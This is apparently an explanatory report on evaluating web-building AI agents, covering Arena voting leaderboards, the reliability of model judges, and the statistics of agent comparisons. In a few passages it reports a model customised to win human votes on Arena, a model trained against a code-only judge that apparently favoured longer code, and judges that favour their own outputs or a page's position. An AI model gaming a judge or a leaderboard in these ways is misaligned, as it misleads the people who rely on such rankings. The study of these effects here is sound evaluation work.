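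A change in the mix of prompts can also change a model's rating. In WebDev Arena, 15.3% of prompts asked for website designs, 12.1% for games and 11.6% for copies of existing sites. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the worst models at games but did much better in other categories. Suppose that, against a typical opponent, a model wins 40% of comparisons on games and 70% on everything else. With games at 12.1% of prompts, its overall win rate is 66%, which puts it 118 rating points ahead of that opponent. If games rose to half of the prompts, its win rate would fall to 55% and its lead to 35 points.

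Many WebDev Arena voters used one of the sample prompts on the main screen. To check whether this affected the ranking, Arena removed duplicates, which reduced the votes from 103,096 to 61,473. Only a few models changed places, so the repeated prompts had not distorted the ranking much.

The winner on the same prompt can change between runs because each model may write a different answer, and a single vote records only one win or loss. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, therefore estimate each model's chance of winning on a prompt from repeated runs. If all win probabilities are treated as equally likely beforehand, a model that wins three of four runs has an estimated $(3+1)/(4+2)\approx67\%$ chance of winning.

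### How Code Arena collects and scores votes

Code Arena replaced WebDev Arena in November 2025. A user enters a request, such as a booking page for a guest house, and two anonymous models each build an app. Each model plans its work and uses tools to create, read and edit files while the user watches. The user can ask for further changes, try both apps and then vote. Arena asks voters to consider whether each app works, how easy it is to use and how closely it follows the request, along with design and taste. Arena stores each vote with the model version, the response time and the environment in which the app ran.

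The new leaderboard started without any of WebDev Arena's votes because people had cast them under different conditions. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters that remove unreliable votes, such as those from users with abnormal voting patterns and those where a model revealed its identity. Since February 2026, Code Arena has ranked single-document HTML pages separately from larger applications built with React, a library for interactive pages. In July, Arena added a separate leaderboard for complete web applications. Arena also sorts prompts into categories and can put one prompt in several, so a vote may count in more than one category.

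Leaderboard entries often specify more than the model. Some include the reasoning level, such as "high" or "max", and a few include the harness, which is the software around the model. GPT-5.5, for example, has a separate entry for OpenAI's Codex harness. A difference between two entries may therefore come from the reasoning level or the harness.

Chi and colleagues' 6,858 comparisons give some idea of how voters behave, but the researchers selected them for quality. They kept only votes by people who had spent between one and ten minutes with the websites, and excluded ties, failed builds, sites that didn't use React and pairs with nearly identical code. Win rates from this dataset would therefore differ from the leaderboard's, which includes cases that the researchers left out.

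### Intervals, ranks and corrections

Arena publishes an uncertainty interval around each rating. In February 2026, Arena (2026) rated the top model 1567 ± 17 after 1,625 votes and the third-ranked model 1503 ± 8 after 9,892. In theory, if a model faces opponents of about its own strength and their ratings are known exactly, its 95% interval after $n$ votes is about $\pm681/\sqrt{n}$ points. This formula gives ±17 for the top model and ±7 for the third. The published ±8 is slightly wider, probably because the opponents' ratings are uncertain too.

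Each model also has a range of possible ranks. On LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (January 2026), the second-placed model had 1481 ± 17 points and a range from second to fifth. These ranges match the rule that two models can trade places if their score intervals overlap. The second model's interval, 1464 to 1498, overlapped with those of the next three models but not with the leader's, which started at 1501.

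More votes narrow the interval, but they don't remove a bias that affects many votes in the same way. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that the model on the left had an advantage, as did a model from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. A simplified version for position is

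$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j+bx)/400}},$$

where $x$ is 1 if model $i$ is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and $b$ is the advantage of the left side in points. If equally good models won 53% of the votes on the left, $b$ would be about 21. The fit would then credit those points to the position instead of to the model.

Arena made these corrections for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, but its announcement doesn't include Code Arena. For Code Arena, Arena says it measures how an interface change affects votes before making the change, and compensates for the effect.

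Arena's description of Code Arena's scoring also doesn't mention a correction for style. Such a correction tries to separate an answer's content from its presentation. It makes sense for a factual answer that wins votes with attractive formatting, but it would be hard to justify for a website, where presentation is part of the work.

### The leaders in 2026

Arena (2026) had collected 391,241 votes on 90 models for its frontend leaderboard by June 19. Claude Fable 5 led with 1654 points, and GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 1593. The 61-point gap means Claude Fable 5 should win about 59% of comparisons between the two. In July, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's rating from votes cast since the start of that month, so its June rating is out of date.

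Design Arena, another platform with anonymous votes, ranked the same two models in the opposite order that week, with GLM-5.2 first for single-round HTML design, ahead of Claude Fable 5 (Gizmochina, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*, attributed the result to the model's reliance on proven page layouts. Such layouts could help more with a single page than with an application that an agent builds in many steps, so the two rankings don't necessarily contradict each other.

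According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, a Bradley–Terry score reflects a model's results against the other models on the same platform. Each platform can choose its own zero point. GLM-5.2's ratings of about 1360 on Design Arena and 1593 on Code Arena therefore don't mean it performed worse on Design Arena.

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly review of Arena's rankings, reported that Anthropic's models still held a strong position on the frontend leaderboard in the week of November 9 to 15. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranked Chinese model, in 12th place. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the separate overall leaderboard. A week later, IT之家 reported that Gemini 4 Carbon had 1527 points there and Claude Fable 5.2, in seventh place, had 1503. With a 24-point difference, Claude Fable 5.2 would be expected to win 47% of its comparisons with Gemini 4 Carbon, so the gap is much smaller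 than the ranks alone suggest.

### Criticism of arena rankings

In April 2025, critics objected that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's chat leaderboard was not the one Meta had released to the public. Arena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to optimize for human preference (Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its rules for model providers. The episode shows that developers can train a model specifically to win votes.

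Testing models anonymously before release creates a related problem. If a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a 95% interval of ±17 points, and releases the one with the highest rating, chance alone would put that rating about 13 points too high on average. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the rating of a model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has enough votes from after its release. These votes remove the inflation if the rating relies mainly on them.

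WebDev Arena was also narrower than its name suggested. Willison pointed out in *WebDev Arena* that it was really a benchmark of React, TypeScript and Tailwind, three popular tools for building web pages. Arena acknowledged that the benchmark excluded other frameworks and that putting all the code in one file was unrealistic. Code Arena's separate rankings for HTML and larger React applications partly address these limitations.

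WebDev Arena required models to return their code in a fixed data format, which also distorted the ratings because they depended partly on how well each model handled that format. In Arena's own tests, every model did better without the requirement. The gains ranged from 13 to 89 rating points, with the largest for a Gemini model. An 89-point difference means that the unrestricted version would beat the restricted version of the same model about 63% of the time.

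A more basic limitation is that votes measure what people prefer after a short trial. A voter who spends two minutes with the guest house's booking page may never select a Friday, so a page that doesn't apply the weekend rate could win because it looks better. In July 2026, Arena (2026) introduced rankings for text and search that account for factual accuracy as well as preference. Similar rankings for websites would require checking what the pages do, for example with browser tests like those in FronTalk and EvoWeb.

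## How reliable the automatic judges of web pages are

A model judge decides the result of every browser test in FronTalk and EvoWeb, and another picks the winners used to calculate FronTalk's usability scores. To check how reliable such a judge is, researchers have people decide a sample of the same cases without seeing its verdicts, then count how often the people and the model agree.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

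Nukrai and colleagues ran this check on 300 of EvoWeb's browser tests, with 100 drawn at random from each of three kinds: tests of new features, of connections between features, and of earlier features. Engineers read the request and the test and looked through the browser agent's screenshots and actions. The table shows the number of each verdict.

| Engineers' verdict | Judge: fail | Judge: partial pass | Judge: pass | Total |
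|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 48 | 7 | 7 | 62 |
| Partial pass | 5 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| Pass | 4 | 4 | 204 | 212 |
| Total | 57 | 22 | 221 | 300 |

The engineers and the judge gave the same verdict on 263 of the 300 tests (48 + 11 + 204), a raw agreement of 87.7%. Agreement is high partly because the engineers passed 212 of the tests, so a judge that passed every test would have agreed with them 70.7% of the time.

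Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if the judge had handed out its 57 fails, 22 partial passes and 221 passes at random. For these counts,

$$p_e=\frac{62\times57+26\times22+212\times221}{300^2}\approx0.566,$$

so kappa is (0.877 − 0.566)/(1 − 0.566) ≈ 0.72. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge that passes everything gets 0. A weighted kappa also gives some credit for near misses, such as a partial pass where the engineers gave a full one. With linear weights, EvoWeb's judge scores 0.78.

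### How often people agree with each other

Suppose a guest house owner and her business partner compare the same pairs of booking pages and agree on which page is better in 65% of them. A model that also agrees with the owner on 65% of the pairs can stand in for her as well as her partner can, so falling short of 95% would not be a good reason to call it unreliable.

In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had two experts compare 100 pairs of web apps from WebDev Arena. The experts agreed with each other on 65.0% of the pairs and with the original voter on only 53.0%. With ties excluded, agreement rose to 91.3% and 77.4%, so the experts mostly disagreed about whether either app was better.

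The researchers then gave the experts a checklist for each request, averaging about 30 yes-or-no items on the page's purpose, visible elements and interactions. Agreement rose to at least 90%, ties included. The researchers also told the experts to put working features before looks, unless the request was mainly about design, and to avoid calling a tie when the pages differed in an important way. Agreement under these rules measures how consistently people apply a shared standard, which isn't quite the same as measuring what they would have preferred on their own.

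An automatic judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. If 70% of visitors prefer one page and 30% prefer the other in every pair, two random visitors agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge that always picked the majority's favorite would agree with a random visitor 70% of the time.

### Pass-or-fail verdicts

EvoWeb's judge is better at confirming success than at spotting failure. It passed 204 of the 212 tests that the engineers passed (96%) but failed only 48 of the 62 that they failed (77%). It was also slightly lenient on tests that connect two features, giving them an average of 0.770 in this sample, compared with the engineers' 0.720. For new features, the averages were nearly equal (0.770 from the judge and 0.775 from the engineers). EvoWeb's finding that joining features is harder than adding them therefore doesn't come from the judge being too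 strict about connections, and the real gap may be larger than the published one.

Most of the disagreements came from 39 of the 300 tests, where the engineers couldn't decide from the screenshots and had to open the website themselves. The judge agreed with them on 38.5% of these tests, compared with 95.0% of the rest. Nukrai and colleagues don't report how often two engineers agreed with each other, so the judge's overall agreement rate of 87.7% can't be compared with a human one.

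In FronTalk, Wu and colleagues had three annotators check 218 tests and compared their verdicts with those of several kinds of judge.

| Judge | Agreement with people (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 50.4 | 0.009 |
| Model that sees screenshots | 70.4 | 0.391 |
| Model that reads the code | 72.5 | 0.421 |
| Browser agent without image tools | 80.2 | 0.589 |
| Browser agent with image tools | 80.6 | 0.592 |

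The paper's main text gives 80.2% and 0.589 for the benchmark's judge, but the detailed results list those figures for the version without the tools for cropping and comparing screenshots. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the two versions differ by 0.4 points, or about one test out of 218. Letting the judge operate the page made a much larger difference. The browser agent agreed with people somewhat more often on features (83.0%) than on design (78.4%).

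EvoWeb's kappa is higher partly because its judge is newer (Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of GPT-4o) and partly because its tests are easier. After inspecting about 200 runs, EvoWeb ruled out tests that needed hovering, dragging or sliders, which its browser agent couldn't handle, whereas FronTalk tests hover effects. Leaving out what a judge is bad at can make it more reliable, but the benchmark's scores then don't cover those parts of a website.

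For WebGen-Bench, Nukrai and colleagues cite 86 to 94% agreement between the automatic judge and human annotators. They give no kappa, and raw agreement can be misleading when most tests fail. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 9.5% on that benchmark before training. If that score is accurate, a judge that always answered "NO" would have been right on 81 to 90% of that model's tests.

### Reading the code or using the page

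A judge that reads code and one that operates the page can be equally accurate but make opposite mistakes. Li and colleagues tested both kinds on 502 small tasks, such as clicking a "Market" tab and seeing a list of cryptocurrencies. Of these tasks, 279 worked and 223 didn't. GPT-4.1, which read the code, and UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces, were each right 75.1% of the time. The published precision and recall imply the following error rates.

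| Judge | Working tasks wrongly rejected | Broken tasks wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 10% | 43% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 30% | 19% |

Judges that read the code accept too much, because code for a feature can look right and still not run. Those that operate the page sometimes fail to find a button that is there, so they reject too much. Both kinds of judge can also take a requirement too literally. One checklist required a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", and the page had the same row under the name "Presentation". People accepted it as equivalent, but the judges didn't, even though they had been instructed to accept equivalent features.

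Chi and colleagues tested newer models on 412 requirements for browser games and found a clearer advantage in letting the judge operate the software. They took the unmet requirements from users' complaints, such as the player falling through platforms, and a person confirmed each fault. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 63.0% of the unmet requirements from the code alone and 71.1% when it could also play the game. It recognized just over 90% of the met requirements either way.

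The reported accuracy, which rose from 77.0% to 81.6%, is the unweighted average of the accuracy rates for broken and working requirements. The share of all verdicts that were correct was lower, rising from about 69% to 76%, because 323 of the 412 requirements were broken and the judge did worse on those. Even with access to the game, the best judge missed almost three in ten faults that users had noticed. Weaker models missed more, with GPT-5.6 Luna identifying 65.2% of the broken requirements.

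### Preferences between two pages

FronTalk's usability judge agreed with people on 69.3% of 150 pairs, with a kappa of 0.563. That kappa isn't comparable with the 0.592 for pass-or-fail verdicts because it uses quadratic weights, which count confusing a win with a loss four times as heavily as confusing a win with a tie. The annotators compared the same recordings of a simulated visitor that the judge had seen, so Wu and colleagues tested whether the judge's verdicts on the recordings match people's, but not whether a real newcomer would have had the same trouble with the page as the simulated visitor.

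WebDevJudge has 654 pairs of web apps from WebDev Arena, including 109 ties, which experts labeled using the checklists. The table shows the percentage of these labels that each judge matched. Some judges compared the two pages directly, while others scored each page separately, and the page with the higher score won.

| Judge | Pages scored separately | Pages compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, screenshots | 54.6 | 60.6 |
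| GPT-4.1, code | 62.7 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1, code and screenshots | 60.9 | 70.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 60.6 | Not tested |
| People | Not tested | 84.6 |

GPT-4.1 scored highest of the models, at 70.3%, which was 14 points below people. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Judging from a screenshot alone worked poorly, and adding a screenshot to the code improved the result by less than a point.

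UI-TARS-1.5 scored pages separately, so its 60.6% agreement shouldn't be compared with the 70.3%. The closest comparison is the 65.0% that GPT-4.1 reached when it scored pages separately with the same checklists UI-TARS-1.5 used. When Li and colleagues combined the two judges and counted an interactive feature as working if either accepted it, agreement rose to 66.2%.

Much of GPT-4.1's disagreement with human judges comes from ties. Its agreement rises from 70.3% to 83.5% when the 109 tied pairs are excluded, which implies that it matched the human verdict on 455 of the 545 pairs with a winner but on only 5 of the ties. This is still below the agreement among experts using checklists, who agreed on about 95% of pairs when ties were excluded.

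### Interaction-as-a-Judge

Chi and colleagues tested how well a judge predicts people's preferences on a larger scale, using 6,858 votes that Code Arena collected in July 2026. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna first visits the two websites separately. It can take up to 30 actions on each and sees a new screenshot after every action. For games, the program pauses the game while the model chooses its next action. A judge then receives the user's request, both sites' code and the recordings of both visits, and predicts which site the voter preferred.

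Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the votes from the code alone. Adding a screenshot of each site raised this to 67.6%, and adding the recordings raised it to 69.1%. The recordings helped most with simulations and games, where a still image shows little of what matters. Random clicking produced some of the gain without any model calls. But GPT-5.6 Luna judged no better with recordings than with code alone. A small model trained on 20,160 earlier votes did best, at 70.8%.

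These results seem to contradict WebDevJudge, in which operating the page didn't help, but the difference in setup probably matters. In WebDevJudge, UI-TARS-1.5 had to complete a checklist, and any failure of its own counted against the page. In Interaction-as-a-Judge, the judge gets the recording in addition to the code.

The 69.1% also can't be compared directly with GPT-4.1's 70.3% on WebDevJudge, because Chi and colleagues filtered the votes. Leaving out ties raises agreement, as GPT-4.1's jump to 83.5% shows. Leaving out failed builds probably lowers it, since they were presumably easy to judge. The one-minute minimum visit should exclude some careless votes, and it may favor a judge that operates the page over one that sees only its first screen. Chi and colleagues don't report results without the filters, so the size of these effects is unknown.

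The votes are noisier than WebDevJudge's labels because each is one person's choice, made without a checklist. Li and colleagues' experts matched such votes only 77.4% of the time when ties were excluded. If Code Arena's votes are similarly noisy, 69% is much closer than it looks to what a careful person would achieve.

WebCraftBench did better, but it was tested on cleaner votes. Liu and colleagues took 197 pairs of sites from Tencent's internal comparison website, had six people review and correct every vote, and had two others check a fifth of the votes. The site people preferred had the higher overall score in 168 pairs, or 85.3%. Agreement depended on how far apart the two sites' standardized scores were.

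| Difference in score | Pairs | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 65 | 73.8 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 86.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 86.7 |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98.0 |

### Order, length and polish

Many judges favor a page because of its position. Li and colleagues showed three models every pair in both orders and told them to ignore the order. GPT-4.1, when asked simply to name the better page, gave the same verdict in both orders for 83.3% of pairs. It chose whichever page came second in 15.8% and whichever came first in 0.9%. At those rates, an agent whose pages always came second would win about 57% of comparisons with an equally good opponent. DeepSeek-V3 leaned toward the first page.

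Chi and colleagues judged each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels this advantage. Li and colleagues also tried calling a pair a tie whenever the two orders gave different answers, but this slightly lowered agreement with people. Among the pairs where a model's answer changed with the order, ties were no more common than wins or losses.

A judge that reads code may also reward length. Chi and colleagues trained one website-building model to score well with a judge that saw only code, and another to score well with a judge that saw only recordings of the sites running. The second model wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its sites built successfully, compared with 81.3% for the first. Each result comes from a single training run, but the difference in length is consistent with the code-only judge favoring longer code.

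Visual polish can mislead people as well as models. Among the 50 WebCraftBench pairs with the largest differences in score, the human vote and the benchmark score favored different pages in one. The voter chose an attractive game page that crashed once play began, while the benchmark gave a higher score to a plain Sudoku page that worked. If the aim is to find usable software rather than to predict votes, it seems wrong to count this as the judge's mistake.

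### Preference for a model's own work

Nukrai and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which language models favored their own outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is both EvoWeb's judge and one of the agents tested, so they had three models from other companies regrade the same applications. The table shows the Grades for five of the eight agents they compared.

| Judge | Grade of Claude Fable 5 | Grade of Kimi K3 | Grade of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grade of GLM-5.2 | Grade of GPT-5.6 Terra |
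|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.694 | 0.684 | 0.607 | 0.552 | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.703 | 0.638 | 0.616 | 0.517 | 0.446 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.658 | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.490 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.582 | 0.529 | 0.489 | 0.416 | 0.357 |

The eight agents form 28 pairs, and each new judge reversed the order of only two or three pairs. All the reversals were among three agents that the original judge had placed within 0.015 of each other. No judge favored models from its own family. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked itself fifth, while GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash ranked it third. It also gave Claude Fable 5 a smaller lead over Kimi K3 than any other judge did. The Qwen judge couldn't be tested for this bias because none of the eight agents was a Qwen model.

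EvoWeb's judge decides whether a stated result appeared in the browser, which leaves little room for taste. FronTalk's usability judgments leave more room for it, and they depend more on which model is the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's usability score was 29.5 points higher than GPT-4o's when Gemini was the judge, 16 points higher when GPT-4o was, and 0.3 points higher when Qwen2.5-VL-72B was. The corresponding gaps in pass rate were 18.9, 17.4 and 9.6 points. The larger usability gap with Gemini as judge might be self-preference, but three judges are too few to distinguish that from ordinary differences in scoring.

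Replacing the judge can't reveal an error that all judges make. In WebDevJudge, most pairs of models gave the same verdict on more than 75% of direct comparisons, although no model matched the human labels on more than 70.3%. The models therefore tended to make the same mistakes, including failing to recognize ties.

### Which verdicts still need people

Current judges are good enough for checking whether a specified, visible result appears after a few clicks, and for ranking agents that are far apart in quality. WebCraftBench supports the second use. Its ranking of 17 models had a rank correlation of 0.89 with Code Arena's, which is based on human votes (1 would mean the same order). When Liu and colleagues replaced the benchmark's judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with Gemini 3.7 Flash, 130 of the 136 pairs of models stayed in the same order. But the average usability score rose from 60.1 to 75.7,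 so a score out of 100 means little unless the judge is named.

People are still needed when the evidence is unclear or the pages are close in quality. In EvoWeb's audit, accepting the engineers' verdicts on the 39 tests that required a visit to the website would have raised agreement from 87.7% to 95.7%. However, those tests are hard to identify, since the engineers recognized them only by looking at the screenshots. Automatic judges are also a poor substitute for people in deciding that neither page is better, and they miss too many faults to certify that a complex interactive page works.

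Human judges may be needed more as agents improve. Wu and colleagues found that the usability of weaker models' websites depended mostly on whether basic functions worked. For stronger models, it depended on finer design choices, such as whether the navigation was easy to find and whether a form confirmed that it had been sent. If the guest house owner is choosing between two sites that both take bookings correctly, the choice depends largely on design, and FronTalk's judge agreed with people less often about design.

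## What makes a comparison between two agents fair and precise

Even with a perfect judge, one agent can score higher than another by chance. A benchmark contains only a sample of the possible tasks, and an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The higher score may also come from unequal conditions, such as a better harness, a larger budget or training on similar tasks.

### Sampling error on ColBench

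If ColBench's designers had written another 1,000 backend tasks in the same way, every agent's success rate would have come out slightly different. The standard error is the typical size of such chance differences. For a success rate $S$ on $N$ independent tasks, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{N}}.$$

The Llama-3.1-8B agent trained with SWEET-RL succeeded on 40.4% of the 1,000 tasks, which gives a standard error of 1.55 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 3 points either way.

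The next-best training method, Multi-Turn DPO, reached 34.4%. If the two results came from independent samples of tasks, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt{1.55^2+1.50^2}\approx2.16$ points. The 6-point gain is 2.8 times that standard error, and two equally good agents would differ by at least that much in about one of every 200 comparisons.

The evidence for the frontend gain is weaker. SWEET-RL's win rate was 5.4 points higher (48.2% against 42.8%), but on only 500 tasks, so the gain is about 1.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. Zhou and colleagues give no error margins in their results tables, so the tables don't show that the frontend gain is less certain than the backend one. In their code repository, they also suggest using 100 frontend tasks for a quick test, but a win rate near 50% on 100 tasks has a margin of error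 of 10 points.

### Comparing agents task by task

These calculations don't account for both agents having attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both agents and some are hard for both, so only the tasks that exactly one agent solved help show which agent is better.

ColBench's published percentages don't reveal how many such tasks there were. The table assumes one possible overlap that fits the two success rates.

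| | Multi-Turn DPO succeeds | Multi-Turn DPO fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET-RL succeeds | 300 | 104 | 404 |
| SWEET-RL fails | 44 | 552 | 596 |
| Total | 344 | 656 | 1,000 |

If $b$ tasks are solved only by the first agent and $c$ only by the second, the difference in success rate is $(b-c)/N$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

With $b=104$ and $c=44$, the difference is still 6 points but the standard error is 1.2, so the gain is 5 standard errors. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 3.6 to 8.4 points, compared with 1.8 to 10.2 without pairing.

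The result of the paired calculation depends on how many tasks both agents solved. If their successes were independent, they would share about 139 solved tasks, and the difference would again be 2.8 standard errors. If SWEET-RL solved every task that Multi-Turn DPO solved plus 60 more, the difference would be 8 standard errors. Pairing would probably make the frontend comparison more precise too, because both agents' pages competed against the same GPT-4o pages. Anyone could check this if the results for each task were published.

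A difference of many standard errors between two trained models doesn't prove that one training method is better in general, because training again with either method might produce a better or worse model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about a comparison of two single runs. The p-value was small and the test correctly described those two runs, but the test couldn't establish that the methods differed because the experiment didn't measure how much each method's results vary from run to run.

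### More tasks or more runs?

Suppose an agent has a probability $p_i$ of solving task $i$. If it attempts each of $N$ tasks $k$ times, the variance of its average success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{1}{k}\,\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}\right],$$

where the bar means the average over tasks. The first term comes from the choice of tasks, some of which are harder than others. The second comes from luck in each attempt, and it is the only one that repeated runs reduce.

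*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much luck affects success rates, using 60,000 task attempts on SWE-bench Verified by three models in two harnesses. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run of the benchmark was used. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Most papers report a single run, and many claim improvements of 2 or 3 points, which could easily be luck.

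The formula gives these margins for an agent that solves half of its tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of 500 tasks.

| Design | Attempts | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, one run | 500 | 4.4 |
| 500 tasks, four runs | 2,000 | 3.6 |
| 2,000 tasks, one run | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| 500 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 3.3 |

To estimate how well an agent does on tasks of this kind, it is therefore better to use the same number of attempts on new tasks than on repeated runs. But writing and checking new tasks takes a lot of work, and some studies aim only to find which agent is better on a fixed set. In that case the first term drops out, and repeated runs are the right way to reduce the remaining uncertainty. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for comparing two versions of a coding agent on a small selection of tasks, takes this approach and warns against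 treating its score as a general measure of software engineering ability.

For a fixed set of tasks, the number of runs each agent needs is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{d^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $d$ is the true difference. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With $\sigma=1.5$, a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs and a 1-point difference about 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same two numbers from the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues.

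### Repeated runs in EvoWeb and FronTalk

Nukrai and colleagues ran each closed model three times on EvoWeb. The standard deviation of the Grade, the benchmark's main score, ranged from 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.043 for GPT-5.6 Luna. These estimates are rough because each comes from only three runs. They are also about 18% smaller than the usual sample standard deviation because the formula divides by three instead of two.

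The researchers decline to rank Claude Fable 5 above Kimi K3, which scored 0.010 lower. Claude Fable 5's score barely changed between runs, but Kimi K3 ran only once, so its variation is unknown. If it varied as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.028), variation between runs could easily explain the 0.010 difference. The three runs also don't show how the scores would change with a different set of 32 applications.

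FronTalk shows how much the choice of tests can matter. Wu and colleagues repeated the evaluation of GPT-4o five times on 382 test cases and found a pass rate of 65.1%, with a 95% interval of ±3.7 points. On all 3,676 test cases, the pass rate was 56.0%, well below that interval. The interval measures only how much the result varies across repeated evaluations of the same 382 cases, which happened to be easier than average.

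With AceCoder, the method that checks each draft against earlier requests, GPT-4o passed 71.2% of the 382 cases, plus or minus 2.9 points. Its intervals without and with AceCoder (61.4 to 68.8 and 68.3 to 74.1) overlap slightly, although Wu and colleagues write that the intervals don't overlap. The improvement of 6.1 points is still larger than its margin of error. The margin on a difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate margins, and here it is at most $\sqrt{3.7^2+2.9^2}\approx4.7$ points.

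### Forty pairs per opponent

Human comparisons are expensive, so samples tend to be small. In *WebCoder*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter frontend agent of the same name and tested it on Webdev-Bench, their own benchmark of 40 projects with four or five requests each. For each project, professional annotators compared WebCoder's result with those of four other agents, without knowing which agent had made which.

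The table counts each tie as half a win. The last column gives the probability that two equally good agents would produce a split between wins and losses at least this uneven.

| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate (%) | Probability by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, WebCoder's starting model | 13 | 17 | 10 | 53.8 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 56.3 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14 | 15 | 11 | 53.8 | 69 |
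| Gemini 3 Flash | 23 | 7 | 10 | 66.3 | 4 |

With 40 pairs, the margin of error on a simple share of wins is about 15 percentage points. Counting ties as half a win reduces it to 12 or 13, which is still larger than WebCoder's lead over any opponent except Gemini 3 Flash. A win rate of 56.3% would need about 150 pairs to be clearly above 50%.

Dou and colleagues emphasize that WebCoder won or tied 72.5% to 75% of its comparisons with each opponent. These rates are less decisive than they sound because ties count for both agents, and Claude Opus 4.8 also won or tied 62.5% of its comparisons with WebCoder. The annotators saw only screenshots, and they disagreed mostly about interactive features, such as whether a filter worked. The study is therefore better evidence about how the pages looked than about how they behaved.

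On the automatic score, WebCoder met 72.8% of the 188 requests in the 40 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 met 65.1%. Even if the requests were all independent, each score would have a margin of error of 6 to 7 points, and requests within one project aren't independent. A paired comparison by project might still show a clear difference.

The judge also adds some noise. When it graded 999 checklist items three times, 89.8% got the same grade each time. A request counts as met only if all of its items, about six on average, get the top grade, so if the inconsistent items were spread evenly, almost half of the requests would contain at least one. Dou and colleagues report close agreement on the overall score across the three passes, so most of these inconsistencies probably don't change whether a request is met.

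### Harness and limits

A comparison between models can be meaningless if they were tested in different harnesses, and until recently models were rarely tested in the same one. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked for earlier results on nine agent benchmarks for the models in their study. They found only two benchmarks on which four or more of those models had been tested in the same harness. In their own 21,730 runs, a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy more often than not, so a report also has to name the setting.

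In a small experiment on the effect of the harness, reported in EvoWeb, Nukrai and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same opening requests in two setups. In WebGen-Bench's setup, the model chooses a template and then generates the application. In EvoWeb's setup, it can also run commands, read the output and revise its work. Haiku did substantially better in the second setup, although the researchers give no figure. It is therefore unfair to compare Haiku's score from one setup with another model's score from the other.

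Running every model in the same neutral harness is the right choice for comparing models. Each company's own harness is better for comparing products, because many companies build a harness for their own models and customers normally use the two together. *DeltaSelect* reports that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, offers both kinds of comparison for the same model and requires at least five trials per task.

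Identical limits can also affect agents differently. EvoWeb allows 20 steps per request. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 13.1 on average and Claude Fable 5 used 4.7, so Haiku probably reached the limit more often. FronTalk instead gave each family of models enough tokens to finish more than 95% of its replies, which meant 10,000 for GPT-4o and 30,000 for Claude Sonnet 4. Webdev-Bench allows 20 minutes per request, including the simulated user's checks, so a capable model can lose points because its server is slow.

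### Money

An agent that spends more can try more ideas and check its work more often. The table shows some models' total cost per application in EvoWeb across all ten requests.

| Model | Grade | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.694 | $14.40 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.684 | $4.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.622 | $3.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | $9.93 |
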